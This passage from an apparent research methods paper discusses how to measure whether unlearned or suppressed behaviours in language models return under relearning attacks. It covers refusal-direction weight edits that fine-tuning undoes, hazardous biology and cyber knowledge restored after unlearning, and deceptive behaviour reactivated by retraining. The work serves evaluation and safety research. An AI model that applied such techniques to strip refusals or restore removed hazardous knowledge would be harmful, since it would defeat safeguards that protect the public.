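The accuracy a model regains through relearning mostly reflects how much the suppression method had removed, not how hard it was to restore. Relearning restored the least accuracy after ATU, which had not suppressed anything, and gradient ascent, which had reduced the model to guessing on every subject. It restored 5.7 points after DPO and 36.5 after RMU, which makes DPO look more durable, yet both models returned to about their original accuracy. Five methods had suppressed the knowledge without destroying the model. Averaged over biology and cybersecurity, relearning restored between 6 and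 30 points for these methods, which was about 95% or more of what each had removed.

The main analysis covers only 11 attacked versions of one model. The change in sensitivity on the unlearned subject had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the accuracy regained, partly because three versions had barely changed and so had almost nothing to regain. Among the five suppressed versions, the rank correlation calculated from the published figures is −0.3. The method can separate unchanged, suppressed and collapsed models, but there is little evidence that it can rank the suppressed ones. In this experiment, an ordinary test of general knowledge would have identified the collapsed models just as well, since they scored between 24% and 27% and the others scored at least 61%.

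Knowing which unlearning method was used is not enough to compare depth across models, because the method may not work on every model. After RMU, Qwen3 32B answered 83.0% of the biology questions correctly, slightly more than before, so its near-zero gain from relearning is not evidence of deep suppression.

Relearning can succeed even after a model collapses, as with the broken Yi model described earlier. Gradient ascent reduced Zephyr 7B to about 26% on general knowledge, but the same small attack restored 16.5 points of accuracy on the unlearned subjects. Chen and colleagues found something similar in a one-billion-parameter model, where gradient ascent had cut the general ability score to 0.199. Fine-tuning on retained text alone raised that score to 0.598, about the same as the control's, and raised the extraction strength of the forgotten text from 0.086 to 0.284. Evaluators should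 report a collapsed model as damaged, separately from one that works normally and resists the attack.

### One kind of edit in five models

Results from different models may not be comparable even when the intervention is similar. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) suppressed refusal in five models by editing their weights to remove or weaken the direction in the activations that produces refusals. They then fine-tuned the edited models for 1,024 steps on a public instruction dataset in which roughly 0.1% of the answers were refusals.

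They define preservation as the share of the edit's effect that remains after fine-tuning. If R₀ is the original refusal rate, R₁ the rate after the edit and R₂ the rate after fine-tuning, then

preservation = (R₀ − R₂) / (R₀ − R₁).

A value of 1 means the edit is still fully effective, and 0 means refusals have returned to their original rate. Glass and colleagues also gave the unedited models the same fine-tuning. The last column of the table recalculates the value using the unedited model's refusal rate after fine-tuning instead of R₀.

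| Model | Original refusal rate | After edit | After edit and fine-tuning | Preservation | Unedited, after fine-tuning | Preservation against unedited model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 4% | 45% | 0.56 | 96% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 1% | 51% | 0.47 | 99% | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97% | 8% | 63% | 0.38 | 99% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% | 12% | 86% | 0.15 | 98% | 0.14 |
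| SOLAR 10.7B | 60% | 4% | 62% | −0.04 | 79% | 0.23 |

Preservation ranged from −0.04 to 0.56, but the result for SOLAR depends on the baseline. SOLAR originally refused only 60% of the harmful requests, and the fine-tuning raised that to 79% even without the edit. The edit had lost all its effect relative to the original model, but kept nearly a quarter of it relative to the unedited model after the same fine-tuning. Using the second baseline moves SOLAR ahead of Qwen3 in preservation.

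The edits also differed between models. Glass and colleagues removed the refusal direction completely from the three Llama models. For Qwen3 and SOLAR, they varied the strength of the edit by layer, tuning it to disturb other behavior as little as possible. These two models had the lowest preservation, so the type of edit may explain part of the gap.

A ratio like this becomes unstable when the denominator is small. In a second experiment, the researchers edited the same models to give shorter answers. Qwen3's answers shrank by 13.7 tokens on average, from 30.8 to 17.1, so a change of one token moves its preservation by about 0.07. Llama 3.1 8B's answers shrank by 85 tokens, so the same change moves its preservation by only about 0.01.

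### Dividing by a control

In an invented example, a behavior returns in model A after 20 fine-tuning steps, while a matching control that never had the behavior needs 2,000 steps to learn it. In model B, the behavior returns after 50 steps, and the control needs 100. As shares of their controls' steps, these counts are 1% and 50%, which are much further apart than the raw counts of 20 and 50. Model A's 1% is strong evidence that most of the behavior was still there. Model B's 50% suggests that much less of it may have survived.

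Comparing one model with another is an established idea in unlearning research. The survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes the Anamnesis Index, which compares how long an unlearned model and a model retrained without the data each take to relearn to within a set margin of the original accuracy. An index close to 1 indicates effective unlearning, and a much lower one suggests that information remains.

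Researchers can get a control most easily when they planted the behavior themselves, because they can train a second copy without it. For a released model, usually only the developer could do the second pretraining run, so outside evaluators often go without a control or use a different model of similar size and ability. If that substitute generally learns faster or slower than the model being tested, the ratio will be inaccurate.

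Researchers can also use controls to compare rates after a fixed amount of training. *UNO* (2025) did this with image generators that had unlearned one class of images. After 50 updates on 20 examples, every unlearned model trained on handwritten digits produced fewer images of the forgotten class than a model retrained without that class. With celebrity faces, every unlearned model recovered more than the retrained model did. These were single runs, but they show that a method's result against a control on one dataset may not hold on another.

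The ratio doesn't show the absolute effort. An attacker can run 50 steps as easily as 20, so neither invented model is safe once its weights are public, whatever their ratios. But even a ratio as low as 1% could mean 2,000 steps against 200,000. A report should therefore give both step counts as well as the ratio.

Some of the training steps may have nothing to do with the behavior. In the relearning tests by Rosati and colleagues, a Llama 3.1 8B that had not unlearned anything still needed 20 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ to get from 48% to 60% on the biology questions. The model unlearned with ELM needed only about three more, so most of its steps probably went to adapting to the test and to the slow start of training. An evaluator can estimate this fixed number of steps with the original model and subtract it. If it were 15 for both invented models, the ratios would be 5/1,985, or 0.25%,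 and 35/85, or 41%.

Uncertainty in both counts also makes the ratio more uncertain. If model B's true average could be anywhere from 40 to 60 steps and its control's from 80 to 120, the ratio could be anywhere from 33% to 75%. The ratio can exceed 100%, as it did for the small unlearned model that took longer to recover a task than its control took to learn it.

### Thresholds, crossing curves and missing readings

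A single threshold for all models is simple but can be unfair. A threshold of 70% refusal would be below the original rate of four of the models that Glass and colleagues edited, but above SOLAR's 60%. A threshold set relative to each model, such as halfway between the control's rate and the original model's, avoids this problem. But the behavior can then count as restored at 80% in one model and 30% in another, which matters to anyone who wants to know the actual risk. Once the evaluator has the curves, reporting results for both kinds of threshold takes little extra work.

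Two models' reactivation curves can cross, just as those of two suppression methods can, so which model's suppression is deeper can depend on the threshold. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) applied one method to two models, QwQ and R1, and then retrained them on examples of deception. After 10 examples, about 4% of QwQ's answers and 10% of R1's were deceptive. After 25 examples, the rates were about 85% for QwQ and 24% for R1. With a threshold of 8%, the behavior returns sooner in R1. With a threshold of 50%, it returns sooner in QwQ, between 10 and 25 examples, and R1's reading is censored because its rate did not reach 50% during the test.

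A censored reading still gives some information if the other count is known. If a suppressed model reaches the threshold at step 50 and its control has not reached it by step 500, the ratio is below 10%. If both readings are censored, the ratio could be anything. Both were censored when Rupa and Andy fine-tuned their edited model on background text. The secret did not return within 50 steps, but a network with random weights did not learn it in that time either, so the test couldn't show whether the edited model had any head start.

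Evaluators should not average censored readings as if they were ordinary counts. If three runs give 100 steps, 200 steps and "more than 500", treating the last as 500 gives an average of 267, which is too low by an unknown amount. The median is 200 however many steps the third run would have taken.

Chance differences between runs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose the behavior returns after 40, 55 and 70 steps in one model and after 60, 75 and 90 in another. The averages differ by 20 steps, with a standard error of about 12, so three runs each are not enough to be confident about the order. Glass and colleagues repeated one condition five times and got refusal rates between 13% and 16%. In that condition, reinforcement learning on Qwen3 14B had hardly weakened the edit, so the spread could be larger where fine-tuning restored most of the refusals.

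### What a report has to state

For others to compare a result with their own, a report needs at least the following:

- **The models.** Name the exact versions and give their sizes. State how often the original, suppressed and control models show the behavior before the test, or say that there was no control.
- **The intervention.** Describe its type, the kind and amount of data, and whether the data contain the behavior. For pushes, give the layer, the tokens affected and the size relative to the activations.
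- **The search.** List the settings tried, including learning rates, optimizer, warm-up and batch size, and the number of attempts behind the best result.
- **The cost.** Give the raw count for every model, with enough detail to convert steps into tokens and computation.
- **The threshold and the judge.** State the rate that counts as a return, the test prompts and how the judge scores answers.
- **The curve.** Publish the rate at every checkpoint, and give the budget for each censored reading.
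- **The variation.** Report the number of runs, what differed between them and the result of each.
- **General ability.** Give scores for the original model, the suppressed model and the model after the intervention, along with any limit on how much ability it could lose.
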